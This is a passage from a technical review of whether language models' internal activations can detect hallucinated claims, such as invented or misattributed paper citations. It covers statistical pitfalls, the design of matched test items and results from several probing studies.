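so 1,000 rounds can't give a value below about 0.001. If the test contains a true and a false claim about each paper, the shuffling should swap labels within those pairs.

Smaller groups need a higher floor because their standard error is larger. Brzezinka's test of whether a signal detects errors about famous athletes used only 42 athletes. For one of his models, which was wrong about 18 and correct about 24, the standard error rises to 0.091. He also compared each result with only a single shuffle, which he notes is too lenient. The test most relevant to false claims about real entities was therefore the least protected against chance results.

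The other remedy is to choose the layer on some items and measure the AUROC on different ones. Orgad and colleagues chose layers on a separate validation set. Brzezinka split his athletes in half 200 times, each time choosing the layer on one half and testing on the other. His probes still averaged an AUROC of at least 0.977 for famous against invented athletes, so the choice of layer doesn't explain their success.

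The inflation varies a lot. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and 0.191 in the worst case. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the inflation was at most 0.019. Inflation should be largest for small, noisy test sets, and a set of hand-checked claims is likely to be small and noisy.

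Researchers select token positions as well as layers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a probe for every combination of the two, which multiplies the chances of a lucky result. Researchers also choose the strength of regularisation, a setting that discourages large probe weights. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) selects it without using the test items, because a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly even if there is nothing to find. If researchers choose anything by looking at results, they have to repeat that selection in every shuffled round. If they instead commit to one score in advance, no correction is needed, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

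All claims about one paper belong on the same side of the train-test split, or a probe may detect the paper instead of the error. Kirin reports that an earlier paper's results were inflated because examples built from the same source item appeared in both training and test data.

### The signals side by side

The last column lists what each signal could detect in principle:

| Signal | Where to read it | Cost | Errors it could detect |
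|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Last token of the name | Labelled examples for training, then almost nothing | Invented papers, along with obscure real ones; no specific false claim that comes later |
| Linear probe | End of the prompt | Same | Errors on questions that the model often gets wrong, including some about famous papers |
| Linear probe | Tokens that complete the claim | Same, plus finding those tokens | Any false claim that the activations register, possibly including wrong associations |
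| IPR and entropy over neurons | Name or end of the prompt | A few sums per layer; no training | Mainly invented papers, along with obscure real ones |
| First-token entropy | End of the prompt | Almost nothing | Errors where several first tokens compete |
| Semantic entropy | Compares complete answers | 5 to 10 answers per question, plus comparisons of meaning | Errors on questions where the answers vary; not a wrong answer that repeats |
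| Semantic entropy probe | End of the prompt or end of the answer | Ten answers per training question, then almost nothing | At best, the errors that semantic entropy detects |

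## Building matched test items

If two groups of test items differ in more than one way, a detector can score well by picking up on a difference the test wasn't meant to measure. For example, true claims about famous papers and claims about invented papers differ in whether the paper exists, whether the model is familiar with it, and whether the claim is true. The length of the papers' titles and the wording of the prompts often differ too. Most of the work of building a test goes into removing the unintended differences.

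### Five cells

Crossing three kinds of paper with true and false claims gives five cells that a researcher can fill:

| Paper | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar-true: Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer | Familiar-false: Vaswani and colleagues introduced layer normalisation |
| Obscure but real | Obscure-true: a little-cited paper, described correctly | Obscure-false: the same paper, described wrongly |
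| Invented | Impossible, because a paper that doesn't exist found nothing | Invented: Harlow and Venter introduced echo gating |

Each comparison between two cells answers a different question:

| Comparison | What differs | What a high AUROC would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar-true and familiar-false | Truth | The signal catches false claims about papers the model knows |
| Familiar-true and invented | Truth, familiarity and existence | The signal follows at least one of the three |
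| Familiar-true and obscure-true | Familiarity | The signal flags correct claims merely because the paper is obscure |
| Obscure-true and obscure-false | Truth | The signal catches false claims about papers the model barely knows |
| Obscure-false and invented | Existence | The signal responds to non-existence itself, or to something odd about invented names |

The test needs obscure real papers because otherwise every real paper would also be familiar, and a signal that tracks existence could not be distinguished from one that tracks familiarity. In Brzezinka's test on athletes, scores for how widely activity spreads over neurons separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in every model. Both groups exist, so a signal of existence would have stayed near 0.5. The same scores separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.70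 to 0.82. Brzezinka suggests that this weaker separation comes from unusual letter patterns in the invented names or from partial familiarity with the real ones.

A model can often infer an obscure paper's subject from its title, so the claims should concern details that are harder to guess, such as the dataset, sample size or number of layers. Every cell should contain the same kinds of claim.

### Choosing papers by citation count and date

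Citation counts are a convenient first estimate of familiarity. For the academic questions in Naboulsi's study, half of the well-known works had at least 10,000 citations and the other half had between 1,000 and 5,000, while the obscure works had between 2 and 49. Leaving out works with 50 to 999 citations keeps the two groups apart. The medical questions have no such gap, because a review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, counted as well known from 50 citations, while other medical papers counted as obscure up to 49. For a test of familiarity, it's better to leave a wide gap in every field.

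The papers must also predate the training cutoff of every model tested. A famous paper published after the cutoff is as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one, and would end up in the wrong row. Naboulsi set the limit at the end of 2022, but the first filter for well-known court cases checked only how often other cases cited them. It let through 45 opinions from 2023 or later, which Naboulsi replaced before running any model.

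A citation count still doesn't establish which facts a particular model can recall. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times, once taking its most probable answer and five times sampling with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none was, and dropped everything in between. For pairs drawn from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they divided the number of questions counted as known for both models by the number counted as known for at least one. The result was about 0.8 for one set of trivia questions and 0.6 for another. A paper that belongs in the familiar row for one model may not belong there for another, so the check has to be repeated for each model.

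For each paper, the researcher needs to record whether the model is familiar with the paper and whether it has learned the fact that the test claim concerns. The rule from Ferrando and colleagues, at least two facts correct, can establish the first, and the six-answer check can establish the second. Both matter because an internal signal may detect errors about facts the model never learned but miss errors about facts it normally gets right, or the reverse.

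### Showing that an invented paper does not exist

Someone who makes up a plausible title may accidentally describe a real paper. Naboulsi screened invented works in two steps.

The first step was a fuzzy title match, which allows for small differences in spelling. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into another. "Gated Echo Layer for Sequence Model" is two changes away from "Gated Echo Layers for Sequence Models". Naboulsi searched four databases of papers and court cases, allowed up to three changes, and rejected any candidate with a partial match.

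This step misses paraphrases. "Echo-Gated Networks for Modelling Sequences" could be the same paper, but many letters differ. The second step therefore compared meanings. A model called SPECTER turns the text of a paper into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is their cosine,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Naboulsi took the five closest results of a title search and rejected the candidate if its cosine with any of them reached 0.85.

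To test the threshold, Naboulsi ran it on 30 pairs of near-duplicate papers. It rejected all 30, and the lowest cosine was 0.912, but a check that misses almost one duplicate in ten would still catch all 30 about 5% of the time. The threshold also rejected three of six pairs of related but different papers. Naboulsi considers this the safe direction for errors, and it is when the aim is to prove that a paper doesn't exist. But the invented papers that survive are unusually unlike real ones, whereas a model's own fabrications may stay close to real work. In a test of internal signals, the invented papers may therefore be easier to detect than the fabrications users actually meet.

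A search also proves little where the databases have gaps. Naboulsi left out state court cases because an invented case could have matched a real one that the database lacked. Papers have the same problem, so it's best to invent them in fields that databases cover well. Machine learning and medicine are reasonable choices.

Brzezinka screened 168 invented names but accepts that a few may belong to real, obscure people. The models would almost certainly not know those people either, so these names still work in a test of familiarity. But they would be mislabeled in the comparison between obscure-false and invented items, which differ only in whether the entity exists.

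### Matching names and prompts

Invented names tend to have more tokens than famous ones, because a tokeniser often keeps common names whole and splits rare ones. Brzezinka tried to match the lengths of famous and invented names, then measured the remaining difference. For athletes, token count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones, which use a different tokeniser. For writers and musicians, the AUROC was close to 0.50. For cities, it was 0.64 in the smaller models, because the names of several major Polish cities are single tokens and no invented name can be that short.

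Token counts must be matched using the tokeniser of the model under test. A practical method is to invent several candidates for each famous paper and keep the one whose title and author names have the same token counts as the famous paper's. Obscure real papers can be chosen in the same way from a larger pool. The results should include token count as a baseline, so that readers can see how much of a signal's AUROC it could explain.

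The prompt should also stay the same in every cell, apart from the names and the claim. Brzezinka used "What do you know about" for both cities and writers. A test of papers can use one sentence frame throughout, with the authors first, then the title, then the claim.

Identical prompts can still produce unbalanced groups if the model refuses some questions. The Polish models almost never refused, but when Brzezinka ran the same prompts on Google's Gemma-4-12B, it refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A refusal contains no claim to score, but dropping refusals shrinks the invented group to names plausible enough for the model to write about, which are probably the hardest to detect. Researchers should therefore report the share of refusals in each cell beside the AUROC.

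### Errors from the model and errors planted by the researcher

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort test sets for hallucination detectors by where the errors come from. Natural errors occur in a model's ordinary use. Researchers can also elicit errors by arranging conditions that make them more likely, or construct them by writing or editing text. Construction takes the fewest resources, yields equal numbers of true and false items, and lets the researcher know exactly which words are wrong.

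Planted errors can also make detection look solved. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses a synthetic test set covering capitals, chemical symbols, literary authorship and the order of the planets. Each fact appears with a right and a wrong answer, such as Paris and Berlin for the capital of France. Probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The wrong answers are false claims about very familiar entities, so taken in isolation, the result would refute the idea that internal signals miss such claims.

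There are two reasons to doubt that reading. The set's 400 items cover only 78 facts, so unless all items about a fact were kept in the same split, the probe may have been tested on wrong answers it was trained on. More importantly, few models would write that Berlin is the capital of France, so the activations may reflect a conflict between the word in the text and the word the model predicted. That conflict may be absent when a model makes its own mistake, because it has assigned the wrong word a substantial probability.

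A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so if the prompt and the words are identical, a false claim produces the same activations whether the model or a researcher wrote it. Planted errors differ from the model's own because they include many claims the model would never make, and they often appear in a different place, such as the user's message instead of the model's answer. A researcher can reduce both differences by placing the claim where the model's answer would go and using only false claims to which the model assigns a reasonable probability. The best source of these is the model's own wrong answers.

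Experiments comparing planted errors with a model's own errors find that results from one kind often don't carry over to the other. Simhi and colleagues trained some classifiers on answers that another model had written to be plausible but wrong, and others on errors the tested model had made itself. When tested on the model's own errors, the classifiers trained on planted answers always did worse. However, the planted set was also built without regard to what the model knew, while the other set contained only questions the model could normally answer.

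*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reports similar experiments on tasks where a model has to stick to a given text or set of data. It scores probes by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are wrong) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In one task, probes scored 0.86 when trained and tested on planted errors, and 0.75 when trained and tested on natural ones. Training on one kind and testing on the other gave 0.66 or 0.17, depending on which kind was used for training. In another task, all four combinations scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Planted errors are therefore sometimes a good substitute for natural ones, but a researcher has to collect some natural errors to find out.

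Editing can also leave traces in the wording. *PARALLAX* examines six popular test sets, four of which put the correct and the hallucinated answer together in the prompt. A score based only on the words of the two answers reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.98 on those four, and about 0.50 on the other two, where models had answered freely. *PARALLAX* flags any internal signal whose AUROC is within 0.05 of that of the word-based score, a sensible rule for planted claims too.

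Natural errors about well-known facts may be rare, so it helps to elicit them. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly every time and changed the prompt. When the new prompt only told the model to be factual and gave one example, the models got between 4% and 12% of these questions wrong. A small Mistral model, for example, placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. When the prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, the models got between 11% and 24% wrong. The correct items need the same altered prompt, because otherwise a detector could tell the two groups apart by recognising the alteration.

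The main result for familiar-false items should rest on natural errors, since those are what users would want a signal to catch. The most useful questions are those the model answers correctly only some of the time, because they supply true and false answers to the same prompt. Simhi and colleagues dropped these middle cases. If there are too few natural errors, elicited ones can fill the gap, as long as the report keeps the two separate. Planted claims suit early work, such as finding the token where a signal is clearest, and cells that a model rarely fills by itself, such as true claims about obscure papers. A signal that misses planted errors will probably miss natural ones too, but catching planted errors is much weaker evidence that it will catch natural ones.

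### Labels and their mistakes

A planted error is already labeled, although someone should still confirm that the edited claim is false. To label natural errors, the researcher has to compare each claim with its source, which takes less work if a language model does the first pass.

Obeso and colleagues checked their automatic labels in two ways. First, a person labelled 50 names, dates and other spans from scratch and agreed with 84% of the automatic labels. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 71% to 92%. Second, they tested the automatic labelling on Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors, which gave the 80.6% recall and 15.8% false-flag rate mentioned earlier.

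The procedure correctly labelled all 729 spans it picked out that contained a planted error. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out for checking. A test with one marked claim per item avoids this selection step, so its labels should miss fewer errors, though they could still include too many false alarms.

As the section on error classes explained, mislabelled claims can create a false gap between invented and familiar papers. If the mistakes are random, their effect on any detector is

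measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of items labelled false that are actually false, and b is the share of items labelled true that are actually false. If half of the claims are false and the labels have the error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured, a is about 0.84 and b is about 0.19. A perfect detector would then appear to have an AUROC of 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear to have 0.66.

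The labels also have to record the kind of error. Obeso and colleagues instructed their checking model to require that an entity be both real and correct in its sentence, so a made-up senator and a real senator credited with something he never did get the same label. That suits a general detector, but comparing the two kinds of error requires a separate label for whether the entity exists.

Some disagreements are about standards more than facts. Brzezinka had a language model grade the same answers about famous athletes in two ways. Under the strict version, the grader judged only whether the answer was correct, and it failed some answers merely because a length limit had cut them off. Under the other version, it required the person's identity and sport to be right, allowed harmless omissions and still penalised invented achievements. The largest model got all five answers right for 19 of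 the 42 athletes under the strict version and for 33 under the other. The grading instructions alone can therefore raise the number of errors in the familiar row from 9 to 23.

People also disagree about which words are wrong, and a signal read at a particular token depends on that choice. Belikova and Rykov analysed 154 answers in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated text. When they compared each annotator with the majority of the others, the F1 was 0.29 for marking exactly the same stretches and 0.65 with credit for overlapping characters. A test that fixes the sentence frame in advance can also fix the token that completes the claim, so annotators only have to decide whether the claim is true.

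Testing a checking model requires a sample with many errors. Naboulsi's checking model agreed with a human on 96% of 50 citations, but always answering "real" would have scored 88%, because 88% of the citations were real. On a second sample, chosen to include more fabrications, the checking model's weighted agreement was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real".

The checking model's standards can also shift over time. Partway through Naboulsi's run, the share of citations it labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed high, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. If a researcher labels all the familiar papers first and the invented ones afterwards, a shift like this will look like a difference between the two groups. Shuffling the items before labelling prevents that, and repeating a few items throughout the run would reveal the shift.

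### The category that came out empty

Naboulsi's "misgrounded" category, for real works cited for the wrong claim, was empty because the checking model was instructed not to judge claims. Naboulsi explains only that the model never returned the label, and that a planned requirement for two annotators to reach a kappa of at least 0.7 therefore didn't apply.

The instructions in the paper's appendix allowed the model only three verdicts: real, fabricated and unverifiable. The model therefore couldn't give a verdict on support, although the paper elsewhere describes this checking stage as the remedy for a database lookup that can't assess support.

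The order of the checks would have hidden most misgrounded citations anyway, because a misgrounded citation names a real work. In the main run, the checking model received only the citations that the database lookup had failed to confirm, not the 8,860 that it had confirmed as real. Naboulsi later sent 6,852 of those 8,860 to the checking model, but with the same instructions.

To avoid an empty category, a researcher should send every real reference to a second check that compares the claim with the relevant part of the source and labels it "supported", "contradicted", "not addressed" or "can't tell". Before the real run, the researcher should plant about 20 misattributions, such as the layer-normalisation claim. If the check finds none of them, the check is faulty.

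### One famous paper, six items

The Transformer paper can supply a small family of planted items. Every sentence has the same frame, with the authors, the title and then the claim:

| Item | Sentence | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claim | Vaswani and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer | Yes |
| Major error | Vaswani and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced layer normalisation | No |
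| Minor error | Vaswani and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, used an encoder with eight layers | No |
| Wrong author | Bahdanau and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer | No |
| Secondary quotation | Vaswani and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, used the existing method of layer normalisation | Yes, but scored separately |
| Invented twin | Harlow and colleagues, in *Gated Echo Layers for Sequence Models*, introduced the Transformer | No |

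The correct claim and the major error end in different words, so a probe could learn that "layer normalisation" means false. Two more sentences fix this, the true claim that *Layer Normalization* introduced layer normalisation and the false claim that it introduced the Transformer. Across the four sentences, each paper and each method appears once in a true claim and once in a false one, so only the combination of paper and method predicts the answer.

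The minor error, which gives the encoder eight layers, also needs a true partner and a balancing pair. The encoder, which processes the input, has six layers, but eight is an easy mistake because the standard version of the network has eight attention heads in each layer. The true partner is "an encoder with six layers". The balancing pair consists of a true claim that each layer has eight heads and a false claim that each layer has six.

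The secondary quotation may be the most informative item because it names the same paper as the major error and ends in the same words, but is true. A signal that tracks truth should rate the major error as more suspicious, whereas one that only reflects how often the paper and the term occur together should give both sentences similar scores.

In the wrong-author sentence, the error is already present by the end of the title, before the claim begins. Reading the signal at the last token of the claim keeps the position constant across items, but a second reading at the end of the title would show whether the signal fades by the end of the claim. The family also needs a true sentence about Bahdanau and colleagues and their own paper on translation, because otherwise their names would appear only in false claims.

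The invented twin changes only the reference and keeps the ending of the correct claim. If the model has learned who introduced the Transformer, the signal might respond to the contradiction instead of the unfamiliar names. A second invented twin, credited with echo gating, removes the contradiction but adds an unfamiliar term. If the signal is high for both twins, unfamiliar names are the likelier explanation. The obscure row needs a real paper with few citations and the same kinds of claim.

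All of these errors are planted, and a strong model may never make some of them itself. Researchers can find the ones it does make by asking it the matching questions, such as who introduced layer normalisation, and can add those errors to the natural set.

The balancing sentences also link families. The papers by Vaswani, Ba and Bahdanau now share names and terms, so all their items have to go on the same side of the train-test split and count as one group in the statistics. A test with hundreds of sentences may therefore contain far fewer independent groups.

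## Results for questions about people, places and other entities

Most of the evidence comes from questions about people and places rather than papers. On these questions, internal signals separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but they are much worse at separating true from false answers about famous people. The size of the gap is uncertain because few of the experiments held familiarity fixed.

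### Errors that draw on the subject

Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a free structured database, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence for a model to complete, such as "The birth date of [person] is". They avoided places because a correct answer could name a city, a state or a country, so the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, which illustrates their argument, was not one of their test items.

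Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 sentences correctly, and Mistral 7B completed 3,354. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers with the blocking test described earlier. They compared the next-token probabilities in a normal run, P, with the probabilities when the model could not draw on the subject's name, Q. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / M(v)) + ½ Σ_v Q(v) log(Q(v) / M(v))

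where M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. With the average for correct answers as the cut-off, Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral made 1,284 and 7,655.

For each class, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, then tested them on 200 more of each. They repeated this with five random splits. They also tried three scores that need no access to activations: the probability of the answer, the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, and the agreement among five sampled answers. The results for Llama were:

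| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

On Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. Some other Mistral figures differ between the paper's main text and its appendix, but these two are the same in both.

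At one threshold, detection caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, the same threshold caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

Associated errors were also concentrated among well-known people. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, Llama answered 5% of questions correctly, and about 1% of its errors were associated. In the most popular group, it answered 52% correctly, and 29% of its errors were associated.

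Cheang and colleagues then tried to train the models to refuse questions they would otherwise get wrong. They trained one version of Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals, plus 1,000 correct answers that it was supposed to keep. It refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. A second version, trained the same way on associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

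The first version refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so its new tendency to refuse did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

### How much of the gap comes from the sorting

Part of this gap follows from how the researchers defined the classes. They called an error unassociated when little information from the subject influenced the prediction, so any probe that picks up this influence will detect such errors.

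The definition also affects the associated class. The researchers sorted only the errors, so the comparison group still included correct answers that hardly depended on the subject. Every associated error depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. A probe could therefore beat chance on these errors by detecting strong reliance on the subject, so even the AUROC of 0.69 may overstate how well it detects falsehood.

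Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the blocking results are expected and offer other evidence. Corrupting the activations directly, as described earlier, affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. They also measured the overall size of the activations at the subject's name. Activations for associated errors were close in size to those for correct answers at every layer, but those for unassociated errors were about 5% smaller in the middle layers. At the last token, a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1 was 0.40 when comparing unassociated errors with correct answers and 0.00 when comparing associated errors with correct answers.

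The clustering result is only partly independent. If little information about the subject reaches the last token, the activations there will mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, which is the same for every subject. The measurements at the subject's name are better evidence, because the model computes those activations whether or not later tokens can use them. Page views are better still, because they come from outside the model. These checks make it unlikely that the sorting created the whole difference, although they all use the same labels.

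A second difficulty is that errors about familiar people are not always associated errors. Even among the most popular subjects, about seven in ten of Llama's errors were unassociated. If the last-token probe detected each type of error as well for these subjects as it did overall, its AUROC on all their errors would be about 0.86, much closer to its 0.93 on unassociated errors than to its 0.69 on associated ones.

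That estimate is probably too high. Many of the unassociated errors in the test concerned little-known people, and page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe that tracked familiarity would therefore do well on the full test but worse among popular subjects. Cheang and colleagues do not report an AUROC for popular subjects alone, which would have been the most useful number here.

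Comparing associated errors with correct answers controls better for familiarity. Page views separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.48, so they were about equally popular. The probes' AUROC of 0.69 therefore suggests that Llama's activations contain some information beyond popularity, but not much that these probes could use.

The probes may also have missed a signal. The best one used only the final layer, and in the paper's analysis, the last token is the end of the prompt, before the model writes its answer. Orgad and colleagues' probes for a chat version of the same model worked better on the answer itself than on the end of the question. Cheang and colleagues also tested only two models, both small and from 2024.

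### Famous athletes and false achievements

Brzezinka directly varied how familiar the names were. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, the better of his two untrained scores separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in all four Polish models. The AUROC for separating famous names from obscure real ones was 0.96 to 1.00, so odd spelling alone can't explain the success on invented names.

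He then tested whether the same signals separate correct from false answers about the 42 famous athletes. Each model answered "Who is this person?" five times per athlete, and a language model graded the answers. An athlete counted as right if at least three, at least four or all five answers passed, depending on the standard. The table shows every combination with at least eight athletes in each group, under the more lenient grading instructions:

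| Model | Passes required | Athletes wrong / right | AUROC, better untrained score | AUROC, probe | Probe's floor from one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4 of 5 | 31 / 11 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1.5B | 3 of 5 | 23 / 19 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 5 of 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 4 of 5 | 17 / 25 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 5 of 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
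| 7B | 4 of 5 | 12 / 30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 7B | 3 of 5 | 8 / 34 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 11B | 5 of 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The numbers follow no clear pattern. In three of the eight rows, the probe scored no higher than a baseline with the labels shuffled once. The untrained scores hardly vary, but some of their best layers are at the start of the network, where the model has done little processing. In the largest model, the best untrained score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for first-token entropy.

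The most impressive result is the probe's 0.93 in the largest model, but it depends on nine athletes. Brzezinka's full permutation tests used larger groups. Scaling up their thresholds in proportion to the standard error gives roughly 0.90 for the largest model's row and 0.85 for the row where the 7B model's probe scored 0.90. Both results are just above their thresholds, while the other six are below theirs. This pattern could come from a weak signal or from chance alone.

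Familiarity also varies among famous athletes. If the nine athletes the largest model got wrong were the least famous of the 42, a familiarity signal could score 0.93 without any information about whether the answers were true. The labels describe athletes rather than individual claims, so the test can't show whether a signal rises when the model adds a championship the athlete never won.

Semantic entropy had the opposite strengths. It separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.83, but predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the three larger models. But the error-prediction results cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. The largest model got 19 athletes fully right under the stricter grading, which leaves 107 errors. If every answer about an obscure or invented athlete counted as wrong, those two groups supplied 84 of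 them.

It is possible to estimate how much of the 0.87 comes from familiarity. In that model, semantic entropy separated famous athletes from obscure ones at 0.93 and from invented ones at 0.83. If it did no better than chance among the famous athletes, its overall AUROC would be

(42 × 0.93 + 42 × 0.83 + 23 × 0.50) / 107 ≈ 0.80

The same calculation for the 7B model gives 0.73, compared with the reported 0.83. Semantic entropy therefore probably detects some errors about famous athletes, but there are so few correct cases that the difference could be due to chance. Average semantic entropy on famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest. Brzezinka points out that larger models answer more consistently about people they have learned about, even when the answer they repeat contains a made-up detail.

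### Correctness across many questions

The first evidence against the familiarity prediction comes from probes that predict correctness directly. Orgad and colleagues' probes did this at the answer tokens. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes did it before the answer, and some of the models they tested were far larger than those Cheang and colleagues tested. Neither team matched right and wrong answers for familiarity. Since accuracy usually rises with familiarity, a familiarity signal would predict part of both results.

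A larger follow-up by Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish entities, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The largest of the original Polish models answered 6% of questions correctly for the least-viewed group and 68% for the most-viewed. A signal that tracked only popularity would therefore predict this model's accuracy quite well.

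In that model, the familiarity score also rose with page views, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation was at most 0.11 in the Gemma and Qwen models, which had less training on Polish. Familiarity is therefore a matter of degree in some models, and a test that treats all famous names as equally familiar does not fully control for familiarity.

The same study also tested whether familiarity scores predict errors beyond what page views and entity type explain. They did in the two models for which Brzezinka gives results (p = 0.013 and p < 0.001). The score could contain information about the particular answer, but it could equally be that page views are a poor measure of how often a name appeared in a model's training data, in which case the extra predictive power would still come from familiarity. On average, detectors that examined the answer predicted errors better than those that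 ran before it, which favours measuring the signal at the claim.

Brzezinka's first study reports that familiarity probes transferred well between types of entity, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. It contrasts them with Orgad and colleagues' correctness probes, which generalised poorly across datasets. If correctness probes detected only familiarity, they should have transferred better.

Probes that score well may have learned features of one dataset rather than anything about truth. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on answers based on supplied documents, and its score fell from 0.80 on those answers to 0.51 on a different set of questions. Their tasks did not require answers from memory, but the result shows that a high score on one dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

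### Errors about facts the model knows

A stronger test compares right and wrong answers about facts the model has learned. Simhi and colleagues did this with errors they had elicited on questions that a model normally answers correctly. Classifiers trained on activations did better than chance at distinguishing these errors from the answers that stayed correct, including at the last token of the question, before the model had answered.

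This controls for more than familiarity with the subject, because the model had shown that it knew the fact itself. It is therefore good evidence that activations reflect more than familiarity. The control is not perfect, because a model may have learned some of these facts less firmly than others, and those facts could both involve less familiar subjects and be easier to disrupt. Many of the errors also came from artificial prompts.

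The researchers also trained a classifier to sort answers into three groups: correct, wrong despite knowledge, and wrong through ignorance. It was right about 50% to 70% of the time, against 33% for guessing. This is weak evidence of a separate signal for each kind of error, because a classifier that recognised only ignorance and guessed between the other two groups would score 67%. The direct comparison between correct answers and errors despite knowledge is more convincing.

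The two kinds of error seem to have different causes. Telling models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and the prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors they made from ignorance.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, studied questions designed to trigger misleading associations. In one example, a model has to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, possibly because it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with him.

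Their main test set asks similar questions about scientists. For a subset of it, they confirmed separately that the model knew the relevant facts. The AUROCs for a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Detector | Scientists, facts known | Scientists, all questions | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three detectors that read activations | 0.57–0.73 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
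| Removing keywords | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The scores on known facts are similar to those that Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors, even though the two teams sorted the errors differently. This similarity is the best available answer to the objection that Cheang and colleagues' result came from how they sorted the errors. But the activation detectors did no worse on known facts than on all the questions about scientists. The misleading clues, which appear throughout the set, probably made the errors hard to detect, rather than the model's knowledge.

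The keyword method first blanks out each keyword in the question and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurement with the remaining keywords. Removing a misleading keyword that caused an error often makes the model switch to the correct answer, while removing the keyword that supported a correct answer usually leaves it with no clear preference. A trained classifier turns these changes into a score.

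Tong and colleagues therefore show that errors of this kind can be detected without outside evidence, although single-pass signals and repeated sampling detect them poorly. Their method needs many runs per question and, in its standard form, two candidate answers. It may suit citations, because "Vaswani and colleagues introduced layer normalisation" has an obvious alternative answer, Ba and colleagues, but Tong and colleagues did not test it on references.

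They also tested the supposed cause, that frequent associations can pull a model towards an answer. They continued training three models on made-up facts about fictional people, repeating some more often than others. The more often a fact appeared, the more the models later preferred the person associated with it. This supports that explanation, though the effect was about ten times as strong in one model as in another.

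Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if some rephrasing of the question or change of settings produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. In tests on two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, detectors that read internal states caught a larger share of confabulations than of semantic illusions.

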